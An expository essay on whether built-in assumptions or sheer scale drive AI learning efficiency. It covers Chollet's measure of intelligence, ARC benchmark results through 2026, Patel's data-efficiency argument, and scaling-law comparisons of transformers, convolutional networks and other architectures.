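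In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that the designers of DeepMind's Go programs built in tree search rather than having the programs learn it. He thinks designers should build in much more, including representations of objects, places and causes. He also wants them to include operations over variables, which would let a program that has learned to double a few numbers double any number. Sutton gave the opposite advice in his essay the following year.

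### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, agrees that people start with such ideas but doesn't give them credit for it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it started with, what it has experienced, and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. Without the weights for different tasks and training histories, his formula is the average over tasks of

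generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Chollet defines priors as the part of the information needed for a task that the system had from the start, and experience as the part it received in training. Generalisation difficulty is high when the test needs a solution very different from any that would have worked in training. He defines all three using the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

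Chollet's measure of intelligence divides by both priors and experience, so neither a chess program full of expert rules nor AlphaZero after 44 million practice games gets much credit for playing well. Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because a designer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough data.

Chollet built a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to make the comparison with people fairer. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that he believes nearly everyone acquires early in life, such as objects, goals, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, which is meant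 to make memorised answers useless.

### Experiments that change the assumptions

Researchers can test how much people rely on such ideas by designing tasks in which the ideas don't help. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) created a simple platform game with ladders, keys and monsters, then produced versions that each removed one kind of clue. In one version, plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects. In others, background textures hid which surfaces a player could stand on, things that worked alike looked different, or the whole game was turned on its side.

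Most people finished the original game in under two minutes. When Dubey and colleagues hid all the main visual clues about objects at once, the average time rose to over 20 minutes, and players explored almost at random. A reinforcement learning program, tested on a smaller game, did about equally well with or without recognisable objects. It took longer only when objects that worked the same way looked different.

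This is strong evidence that people's speed on the original game came largely from what they already knew. Some of that knowledge may have been innate, such as the expectation that things fall, but some must have been learned, such as the fact that keys open doors. Even in the hardest version, people kept their general skills in seeing, moving and planning, so the experiment doesn't show how well a person would learn without any assumptions.

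In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis and colleagues ran the opposite experiment by giving a program some of these ideas. The program assumes that a game consists of objects of various types, and that rules specify what happens when two types touch. It tracks which rules fit its observations, deliberately touches objects whose effects are still unknown, and plans using the most likely rules. On 90 simple video games, it learned about as quickly as people, within minutes of play. A standard deep reinforcement learning program needed far more experience on most of them.

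However, the program received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. Tsividis and colleagues had also written the games in the same kind of language that the program used for its theories, so its list of possible rules included the right ones, as did that of the exactly right learner in the worked example. The result shows that ordinary inference methods can be as sample-efficient as people if they have suitable assumptions, but not that anyone can write down suitable assumptions for life outside such games.

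Assumptions don't have to be part of a program's structure. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) put them into a network's starting parameters in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. Their method has three steps:

1. Write down a probability distribution over artificial languages, which favours languages with short descriptions built from operations such as repetition and nesting.
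2. Draw many languages from it, and let the network try to learn each one from a few examples.
3. After each attempt, adjust the parameters the network started with so that it would have learned that language better.

The network's structure stays the same, so the bias is soft. McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 artificial languages. It learned from small samples about as well as a program that reasoned explicitly from the same distribution, while an ordinary network needed many more examples. It also took much less time than the explicit program, which could take days on one language. When they then trained it on about 8.5 million words of English spoken to children, its advantage over an ordinary network was small, perhaps because English contains so much that the artificial languages lack.

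Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, found a larger benefit from material that resembles language even less. They first trained a transformer on grids of symbols that change according to simple random rules. To predict the next state, the network had to work out each rule from the preceding states. After training on 160 million tokens from these grids, it learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network that started from scratch. It also did better than a network first trained on ten times as much web text.

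The grids contained no people and no facts about the world. The network learned to look for hidden rules, which is much more general than the ideas on Marcus's list. But a factor of 1.6 improves only the coefficient, and it is tiny compared with the gap between how much text models and people learn from.

Some programs learn quickly with no such preparation. Wang and colleagues (2024) limited *EfficientZero V2* to about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, as much practice as the human tester had. The program learns a model of how each game responds and uses it to try out moves in simulation. It beat the tester's score on 15 games, and its median score was 1.29 on a scale where random play gets 0 and the tester gets 1.

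The human tester far outscored the program in games that require exploration and rarely reward players. In Private Eye, a detective game, the tester scored about 70,000 and the program scored 100. People also stayed ahead in Frostbite. Human assumptions therefore seem to matter most when a learner gets little feedback. In fast games with frequent rewards, extra computing made up for the lack of these assumptions.

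### How much data people and models receive

In 2026, human sample efficiency became a point of dispute about the future of language models. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that models have improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data, and that they learn hardly any better than they did a few years ago. He estimates that people hear and read 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He says frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls "close to a million fold" more.

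His figure for people is reasonable. Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day comes to about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words at 2,000 words an hour. His ratio of a million to one fits only the upper end of his range for models, since 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million, and a ratio of a million would take 200 trillion. Meta says it trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. The gap is huge on any of these numbers, but its size depends on what counts as data.

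| What is counted | Person | Model | Model's data relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, low end of Patel's range for models | 200 million | 10 trillion | 50,000 times |
| Words, Llama 4 Scout | 200 million | 40 trillion | 200,000 times |
| Words, high end of the range | 200 million | 200 trillion | 1 million times |
| Words and senses, by Patel's estimate | 10–100 billion | 40 trillion | 400 to 4,000 times |
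| Bits of information, counting a child's vision to age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | one-fifteenth |

The last row uses an estimate from *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006). Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. The second eye adds only a little because it sees nearly the same scene, so the calculation uses 12 million bits a second for both eyes and multiplies that by 200 million waking seconds. For the model, it assumes 4 bits of information per token. By this measure, a 12-year-old has received more data than the model.

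That comparison is much less favourable to the model than it should be. Branwen, who wrote *The scaling hypothesis*, objects in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that most of what people see is highly predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. Patel adds that people who have been blind or deaf from birth are as intelligent in general as anyone else. If intelligence depended on the amount of sensory data, they would be at a great disadvantage.

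Another reply to Patel is that people have had earlier training too. A teenager may learn to drive in 20 hours, but she has spent 16 years learning how objects move, and evolution shaped her brain before that. It is fairer to compare her with a trained language model than with a network that starts from random numbers. A trained model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing it once in its prompt.

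On evolution, Patel replies that the genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, is far too small to hold the parameters of a large trained model. The true figure is about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of the genome's three billion letters carries two bits, and this strengthens his point. He thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings and goals for learning, while the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

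But strong assumptions don't need much storage. A few lines of code can specify rotation symmetry, for example, and a genome could likewise set up a brain to expect objects or to find faces interesting. Patel's calculation rules out inheriting trillions of trained parameters, but it allows for the short list of ideas that Lake and colleagues propose.

He also argues that earlier training can't explain why already trained models still need so much expert teaching to learn new skills. According to Patel, companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have, even formatting Word documents. An educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language. This is his best argument, because both learners start with a broad education. The evidence is still indirect, because a company that sells one model to millions of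 customers has good reason to pay for reliability, even if a few examples would produce passable work.

### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger networks learn more from each example, and the brain is very large. Patel estimates that it has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while a current frontier model has roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, which is very uncertain, people might need fewer examples just because their brains are larger.

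Patel replies that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data for the same loss. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, confirms this. With the best split of computing between size and data, the size term is b/a times the data term, or 0.28/0.34 ≈ 0.82. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can be 1.82 times larger without raising the loss. The amount of data can therefore shrink by a factor of

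1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

The factor for Chinchilla, which had a smaller size term than this split implies, is a little over four, and both factors are far below 50,000.

The calculation assumes that the formula still holds for networks trained in the same way but vastly larger than any in the experiments. It also measures learning by loss. A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's site objects that people would do much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so they would not look efficient at all on that measure. Another commenter points out that a small improvement in loss could produce a large improvement in how quickly a model learns new tasks. These are fair objections to the exact factor, but they aren't evidence that size alone would close the gap.

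Branwen thinks extreme size could help if people also changed the training. He speculatively proposes that brains and language models strike the bias-variance trade-off differently. In his view, language models have low variance and store enormous numbers of facts and shortcuts, which makes them reliable on material like their training data, but many of those shortcuts are wrong elsewhere. He suggests that brains have low bias and remember far less, but eventually find rules that hold much more widely.

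Branwen's model for how this could happen is "grokking", a pattern in small networks that learn arithmetic. The network first memorises every training example while getting nearly every new one wrong. If training continues long enough, with a penalty on large parameters, it sometimes begins to get the new examples right too, because it has replaced the memorised answers with a general procedure. He proposes training a network with perhaps 100 trillion parameters on only about 100 million words, changing its parameters in unusually large steps so that it doesn't stop at memorisation.

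In this account, people's advantage comes mainly from size and a style of learning, and doesn't require built-in ideas of objects or agents. Branwen questions whether evolution supplied much useful knowledge, noting that some animals can run within hours of birth, while a human baby cannot crawl for over 5,000 hours. He also says that attempts to trace complicated social behaviour to separate inherited modules have failed completely. But late crawling is weak evidence about whether infants understand objects, since a baby may expect a hidden toy to still exist long before it can fetch it.

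Researchers can test this proposal. If it is right, a huge network trained this way should perform worse than its rivals for much of its training and then generalise much better, especially on hard arithmetic and on images altered to fool networks. Grokking in small networks trained on arithmetic doesn't show that this will happen with language.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the puzzles' weaknesses

ARC was meant to be hard for systems that had plenty of data but learned inefficiently, and for years it was. In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. A leading model scored 3.0% on it that May. By December the best verified commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. OpenAI's own table from September 2026 lists a score of 95.0%.

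These scores come from general commercial models, whose makers don't publish enough about the training to explain the improvement. The foundation's annual contests are more informative because all the winning programs are open source. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the winner, NVARC, which solved 24.03% of the puzzles in the private test. Its team generated large numbers of artificial puzzles to train on, and built on an earlier program that used test-time training, in which a program further adjusts its parameters using the example pairs in the puzzle it is about to solve.

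The runner-up scored 16.53% with a language model that was designed for two-dimensional grids and repeatedly revised its own answers. It also compared possible answers from different perspectives. These techniques build in some knowledge of the puzzles, but none amounts to the kind of theory of objects and agents that Marcus wants.

Very small networks provide the clearest evidence that scale is not the only explanation. ARC Prize gave its top 2025 paper award to *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks* by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau. Her network has 7 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's number. It improves a draft answer by applying the same two layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding parameters. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in the original ARC and 8% in ARC-AGI-2, better than several large language models of the time.

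The network didn't read any internet text, but it did train on puzzles of the same kind as the test. Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained it on about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated or reflected. The network learns from these copies that such changes usually leave the rule intact, much as a network can learn about symmetry from rotated molecules. So it succeeded because of recursion and carefully chosen data, which the headline comparison of parameter counts leaves out.

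Scores were much higher in the 2026 contest. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams exceeded 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 test, and that the best, Fields Model, reached 91.25%. Programs had to run without an internet connection. Fields Model's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says its winning system used open-source AI. Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is close to Opus 4.5's score from a year earlier, though on a different selection of puzzles.

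### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

The foundation released a different kind of test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It contains 135 small video games with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The task resembles the one in Dubey and colleagues' experiment, except that ordinary people can still do it.

The scoring is also closer to Chollet's definition because it counts how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the formula. For each level, the score is

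(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and a program needs 100, the program gets 1%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A program therefore gets no credit for being faster than that player, so even a score of 100% wouldn't prove that it was superhuman.

| Reported | Model | Standard setup | With the provider's own memory features |
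|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Some of the early failures occurred because the models had strong expectations from their training data that were wrong for these games, not because they lacked assumptions. The foundation studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the models repeatedly mistook new games for Tetris, Pong and other old ones. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, when the game was about combining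 keys.

They also struggled to combine what they learned. In a game about painting, Opus 4.7 noticed that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. It might have lacked a person's idea of cause and effect, though a later result on the same game suggests a more mundane problem, at least for some models.

The official setup at the time discarded a model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the painting game when it could keep its reasoning and summarise older material when it ran out of room. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first level. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, its overall score rose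 from 7.8% to 38.3%. That is nearly a fivefold increase, although the increase in OpenAI's title is threefold.

The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so further training or new data cannot explain the difference. The settings contain nothing about objects, agents or these games. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts them for this reason but rules out software made specifically for the test. Memory of this kind is closer to Sutton's general methods than to the knowledge Marcus would build in.

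Task-specific software can fail badly on new games. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written special instructions and tools, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The instructions worked like an assumption that fits one task but doesn't help with the next.

In September, GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap between setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard setup, which by then let a model carry forward notes it had selected. EconoTimes (2026) reports 99.9% in a setup that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. The standard score is better for comparing companies, but the higher score is also relevant to whether the model can learn new games at all, since people are allowed to remember what they were thinking.

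The newest results continue the trend. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%. If its efficiency were the same on every level, that score would mean it needed only about 11% more actions than the human benchmark.

### Scale, structure or targeted data

Memory features account for much of the difference between setups, but they can't explain why scores in the standard setup rose from 0.37% to 81.2% in nine months. Newer models might be larger, trained more on games and puzzles, or trained with better methods. Companies had an incentive to prepare for these tests because, as ARC Prize noted in 2025, all four major American AI companies were reporting ARC scores with new models. The games in the scored test are hidden, so a model can't memorise them, but a company can still train it on thousands of similar games.

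The open contest gives only a partial answer, because the winning teams combined several techniques. ARC Prize describes the leading ARC-AGI-3 entry at the end of June, by the team Tufa Labs, as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running code. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the contest with 72.56%. A small model with a good setup can therefore beat much larger models with worse ones. But the small model had already learned language and programming from a great deal of human text, so its success doesn't show that large-scale training is unnecessary.

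These results count against the strongest form of Marcus's advice. Programs now solve puzzles about objects, counting and goals even though their designers did not build in those ideas, at least not in the explicit form he recommends. The results count less against the view of Lake and colleagues, who allowed that a learner might acquire its basic ideas from experience. A model that has learned to expect hidden rules and persistent objects can then learn a new game quickly, as a person can.

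Chollet's definition also still holds, but a high ARC score is weaker evidence of intelligence in his sense than it seems. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a new game but not the trillions of tokens and unknown number of practice games it trained on beforehand. Chollet's formula would include that training in the denominator. For a person, the denominator would have to include childhood and whatever evolution contributed, and nobody can reliably measure either on the same scale as a model's training.

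## Whether architecture changes how fast error falls

The companies behind the rising ARC scores changed the size, data and training of their models together, so the scores don't show how much architecture contributed. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers train several architectures at a range of scales and compare their scaling laws. Whether a learner with weaker assumptions overtakes one with stronger assumptions, which is the first step of the argument, depends on which part of the scaling law the architecture changes.

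A convenient measure for this is the compute multiplier. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, define it as the computing a standard network needs to reach some loss, divided by the computing a rival needs to reach the same loss. Suppose both networks have the same floor, and their losses above it are A₁ × C^(−g₁) for the standard network and A₂ × C^(−g₂) for the rival, where C is computing. Setting these equal gives

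multiplier = (A₁/A₂)^(1/g₁) × C^(g₂/g₁ − 1),

where C is now the rival's computing.

If the exponents are equal, the second factor is 1 and the multiplier is constant. A structured network that needs a third of the computing a more flexible one needs to reach the same error at small scale will then need a third at any scale, and the flexible network never overtakes it. If the exponents are 0.10 for the standard network and 0.15 for the rival, the multiplier grows as the square root of computing, so every hundredfold increase in computing makes it ten times larger. If the floors differ, the network with the lower floor eventually gets ahead, as in the worked example. A flexible learner that starts behind can overtake a structured one only if it has a better exponent or a lower floor.

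### Recurrent networks, transformers and their variants

In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, measured how error fell with more data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, error fell roughly as a power of the amount of data. Better architectures moved the curve down without making it steeper. Chen and colleagues cite this work as one source of what they call the conventional wisdom, that architecture generally changes only the coefficient of the power law.

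Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found an exception in 2020 when they compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and must store what it has read in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in its context. The two did about equally well on tokens near the beginning of a passage, but the LSTMs soon stopped benefiting from additional context, while the transformers kept improving. As a result, the transformers had a better exponent for model size.

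This fits the popular argument well. The fixed memory is a restriction that training can't remove, and the network without it gained more from scale. But its advantage came from long passages, so tests on short passages alone might have shown no difference between the two designs.

Yi Tay and colleagues at Google later compared ten architectures, including standard transformers, several transformer variants, and convolutional networks. The best architecture at one scale was not always the best at another. Viering and Loog's warning about benchmarks with a single training set size therefore also applies to benchmarks with a single model size.

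Researchers have since found some changes whose advantage grows with scale and others whose advantage stays roughly constant. Chen and colleagues report that scaling laws fitted by Krajewski and others predict a growing advantage for mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers as the training budget increases. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Other researchers found that Muon, a newer method of adjusting parameters during training, gave a roughly constant 40% gain in computing efficiency across scales. But that result depends on how the models grow. When Chen and colleagues increased width and depth together, Muon's advantage over the older method shrank with scale.

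### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The best-known case of a flexible network overtaking a structured one is in image recognition. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches and fed them to a standard transformer as if they were words. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The network starts training with no information about which patches are next to each other and must learn this from the images.

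They compared these vision transformers with ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks. After training on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images, the transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size, and larger transformers did worse than smaller ones. The transformers overtook the ResNets when both were trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million labelled images. The largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet after 2,500 core-days of training, while a large ResNet trained on the same collection reached 87.54% after 9,900 core-days.

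In a more controlled comparison, the transformers needed a quarter to half as much computing as ResNets to match their performance. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried hybrids, in which a convolutional network processed the image before the transformer did. The hybrids did slightly better than the plain transformers when computing was limited, but this advantage disappeared in larger models. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

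However, the ResNet design was already several years old. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a modernised convolutional network, ConvNeXt, and tests the widely held view that vision transformers do better at scale because they have fewer built-in assumptions. ConvNeXt matched or outperformed Swin transformers of similar size when both were trained on a larger version of ImageNet. But Swin is a weaker test of flexibility than Dosovitskiy's design, because each patch can draw information only from others within a local window.

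Hybrids also did better than Dosovitskiy's results suggested. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with a transformer's attention and reached 90.88% accuracy on ImageNet after training on a collection of about three billion images. The best plain vision transformer trained on that collection had scored 90.45%.

Smith, Brock and colleagues ran the largest test of purely convolutional networks in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They trained a family of networks called NFNets on about four billion labelled images, using from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. The loss on images held out from training fell as a power law in the amount of computing used. They then trained the networks briefly on ImageNet and compared their accuracy with published results for vision transformers.

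| Network | Type | Core-hours of main training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 (estimated) | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 (estimated) | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 (estimated) | 90.45% |

With one more training technique, the NFNet reached 90.4%. So the convolutional assumptions made no noticeable difference at a matched budget. The comparison isn't exact, because the transformers trained on a slightly smaller collection and NFNets run especially well on TPU-v4 chips. All four networks also score so close to 90% that errors in ImageNet's labels could hide a real difference between them.

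Smith and colleagues think their result reinforces Sutton's lesson, since computing and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. The result supports his emphasis on scale, but it counts against his claim that built-in knowledge holds a system back in the long run, because convolution is built-in knowledge about images and NFNets kept improving throughout the range. Smith and colleagues didn't fit a matching scaling law for transformers, so one design could still have a slightly better exponent.

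Plain multilayer networks have weaker built-in assumptions than vision transformers. They have no patches, convolutions or attention, and every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. In 2023, Gregor Bachmann and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that the accuracy of these networks rose with more training data and larger networks, reaching 95% on CIFAR-10, 82% on CIFAR-100 and 58% on ImageNet with corrected labels. Dosovitskiy's largest transformer scored 99.5%, 94.55% and 90.72% on the same tests.

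Scale made up for much of the missing structure, at least on small photographs. On ImageNet the gap remained very large, though Bachmann's team also used far less computing. Their results don't show whether a plain network would eventually catch up, or how many images that would take.

### Theories in which the data determines the exponent

An early theory explains why architecture might have little effect on the exponent. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that the exponent depends on the number of dimensions along which the data really varies. A video of a turning head has thousands of pixels per frame, but if only the angle changes, a single number describes the differences between frames. If the data varies along d dimensions, their argument goes as follows:

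1. A network with N parameters divides the range of possible inputs into about N regions and fits a roughly flat surface in each.
2. The width of a region shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d).
3. A flat surface misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to the square of the region's width.
4. The squared error is therefore proportional to the fourth power of the width, or N^(−4/d).

With eight dimensions, the exponent is 0.5, so halving the error takes four times as many parameters. With 40 dimensions, the exponent is 0.1, and halving the error takes about a thousand times as many. Kaplan's group measured an exponent of 0.076 for language models, which would correspond to about 53 dimensions.

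Yasaman Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to training data, which also limits how finely a network can resolve differences between inputs. They treated separately the simpler case in which a network of fixed size receives more data. In that case, the gap between the network's error and the error's final value shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the amount of training data, and the rate doesn't depend on the data's dimension.

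On this theory, correct structure improves the exponent only if it reduces the number of dimensions the network has to learn about or lets the network fit something better than a flat surface in each region. Like the formula for smooth relationships, the theory therefore can't explain the large differences in molecular exponents that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured. It is also hard to apply to text, because words are separate symbols and sentences don't vary continuously in any obvious sense.

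Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, avoid this problem by starting from two properties of text. They found that the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly in proportion to n^(−β). The next token also becomes easier to predict with more context. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty exceeds its limit by an amount roughly proportional to n^(−γ).

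A model can use a connection only if it stands out from chance patterns in the training data. With P training tokens, chance patterns have a strength of about P^(−1/2), so the model can detect connections up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the formula for uncertainty gives

loss above the floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of 0.185. At that rate, 3.4 times as much data doubles the usable context, which lowers the loss above the floor by about 20%. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The measured learning curves of GPT-2-style transformers agreed well with both predictions, and those of LLaMA-style transformers also fitted the TinyStories prediction.

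This is impressive because Cagnetta and colleagues didn't adjust the exponent to fit the learning curves. They used trained models to estimate γ, but several kinds of model, including some that weren't transformers, gave consistent values. However, the models in the largest experiments could use connections across only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can process very long documents.

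Architecture still matters under the theory, which assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context in which it can detect connections. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and several older methods to fail at this and have much worse exponents. They suggest that many deep architectures, possibly including convolutional ones, might share an exponent on a given body of text and differ only in their coefficients.

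### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that today's language models share the same exponents whatever text they train on. They propose the formula

L = L₀ + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ,

where L₀ is the floor, τ is the amount of training (the sum of the step sizes), m is the network's width and ℓ is its number of layers. Data and architecture affect only the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃.

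The power of 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. When one token should get nearly all the probability, the signal for further adjustment fades as the network gets closer to that target, so training slows down regardless of the details of the text. The width term arises because a network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. Doubling the width halves this interference. Liu and Gore also think that most layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out, so doubling the number of layers halves their contribution to the loss.

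The number of parameters, N, is about 12m²ℓ, where m is width and ℓ is depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), so the loss due to limited size falls as N^(−1/3). If the amount of training data, D, is substituted for training time, the loss due to limited data falls as D^(−1/3). With the best split of computing, C, both N and D then grow as C^(1/2), and the loss above the floor falls as C^(−1/6). Halving that loss takes 64 times the computing, close to the factor of about ninety from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit.

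Liu and Gore tested the formula on existing measurements from three families of transformers. In four models from the Pythia family, the fitted exponent for training time was between 0.31 and 0.37, close to the predicted 1/3. The evidence on width and depth was weaker because the Pythia family contains only eight sizes. All three families are fairly similar transformers, so the agreement can't show that a very different network would have the same exponents. Liu and Gore present their idea as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

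Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/3 for data is well above the 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta's team derived. Liu and Gore suggest that both may be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, and the statistics of the text matter more. Later, the predictions concentrate on fewer tokens, and softmax determines how fast error falls. If either theory is right about current language models, redesigning a transformer would usually reduce the computing needed to reach a given error by a fixed factor.

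### Designs that change the exponent

Built-in structure can clearly improve the exponent in an artificial setting. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues generated sentences from invented grammars in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025). Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol. A rule replaces it with two symbols, more rules replace each of those with two more, and after four rounds there are 16 visible tokens. In one of the languages, each level has 16 possible symbols, and each symbol has four equally likely rules. The network sees the first 15 tokens and must predict the last.

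They compared a transformer with a convolutional network designed to match the grammar. Each of the convolutional network's four layers combines neighbouring pairs, as the rules do, and uses the same parameters for every pair in the layer. Their theory predicts that the transformer needs 16 times as much data to discover each further level of the grammar, and the convolutional network only four times as much. Discovering a level reduces the loss above the floor to about a quarter, so the predicted exponent is 1/2 for the transformer and 1 for the convolutional network. The trained networks followed these predictions closely.

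The convolutional network's advantage came from sharing parameters across positions. Cagnetta and colleagues tested a network that also combined neighbouring pairs but had separate parameters for each position. Its error fell as fast as the convolutional network's at first, then at the transformer's slower rate. The same grammar rules apply everywhere in a sentence, so a network that shares parameters can use what it learns about a pair in one position at every other position.

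Here again, the built-in assumptions were exactly correct, because the designers knew the grammar's branching pattern and built the network around it. Nobody can do this for English, where phrases vary in length and meaning often depends on distant context. The result refutes the general claim that architecture can't change exponents, but it is weak evidence about whether convolution would help a real language model.

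Chen and colleagues report a change in the exponent on ordinary web text. They divide a transformer into an opening section, two consecutive cores and a closing section. Partway through training, usually after the halfway point, they copy the cores so that the text passes through four, and let the copies develop separately. They also add a "boundary operator", which rescales the network's internal state between sections and mixes the opening section's output back in. Without this operator, the state tends to grow from layer to layer until later layers hardly affect it.

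They trained models with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and tuned the settings of each architecture separately.

| Change to a standard transformer | Compute multiplier at 10¹⁸ operations | At 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| More layers for the same width | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| More layers and boundary operator | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| More layers, boundary operator and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

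Extra layers alone gave a fixed 8% advantage, as the conventional wisdom predicts. The boundary operator and growth during training helped more as scale increased. With all three changes, the exponent rose from 0.1113 to 0.1168. According to the formula for the multiplier, this small difference increases the advantage by about 12% with each tenfold increase in computing, so doubling the advantage would take more than a million times as much computing.

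A 7.4-billion-parameter model that grew during training scored 0.3865 on CORE, a suite of 22 language tasks. GPT-3 13B, a 13-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's 2020 model, scored an estimated 0.3852 with roughly 20 times as much computing. But the two models learned from different data, and Chen and colleagues call the factor of 20 indicative rather than a controlled comparison. Compared with their own standard transformer trained on the same text, the growing model had a computing advantage of 1.8 times at that budget, measured by loss. Measured by CORE score, their fitted curves put the advantage between 2.5 and 3.5 times. Most of the factor of 20 must come from other differences, such as better data.

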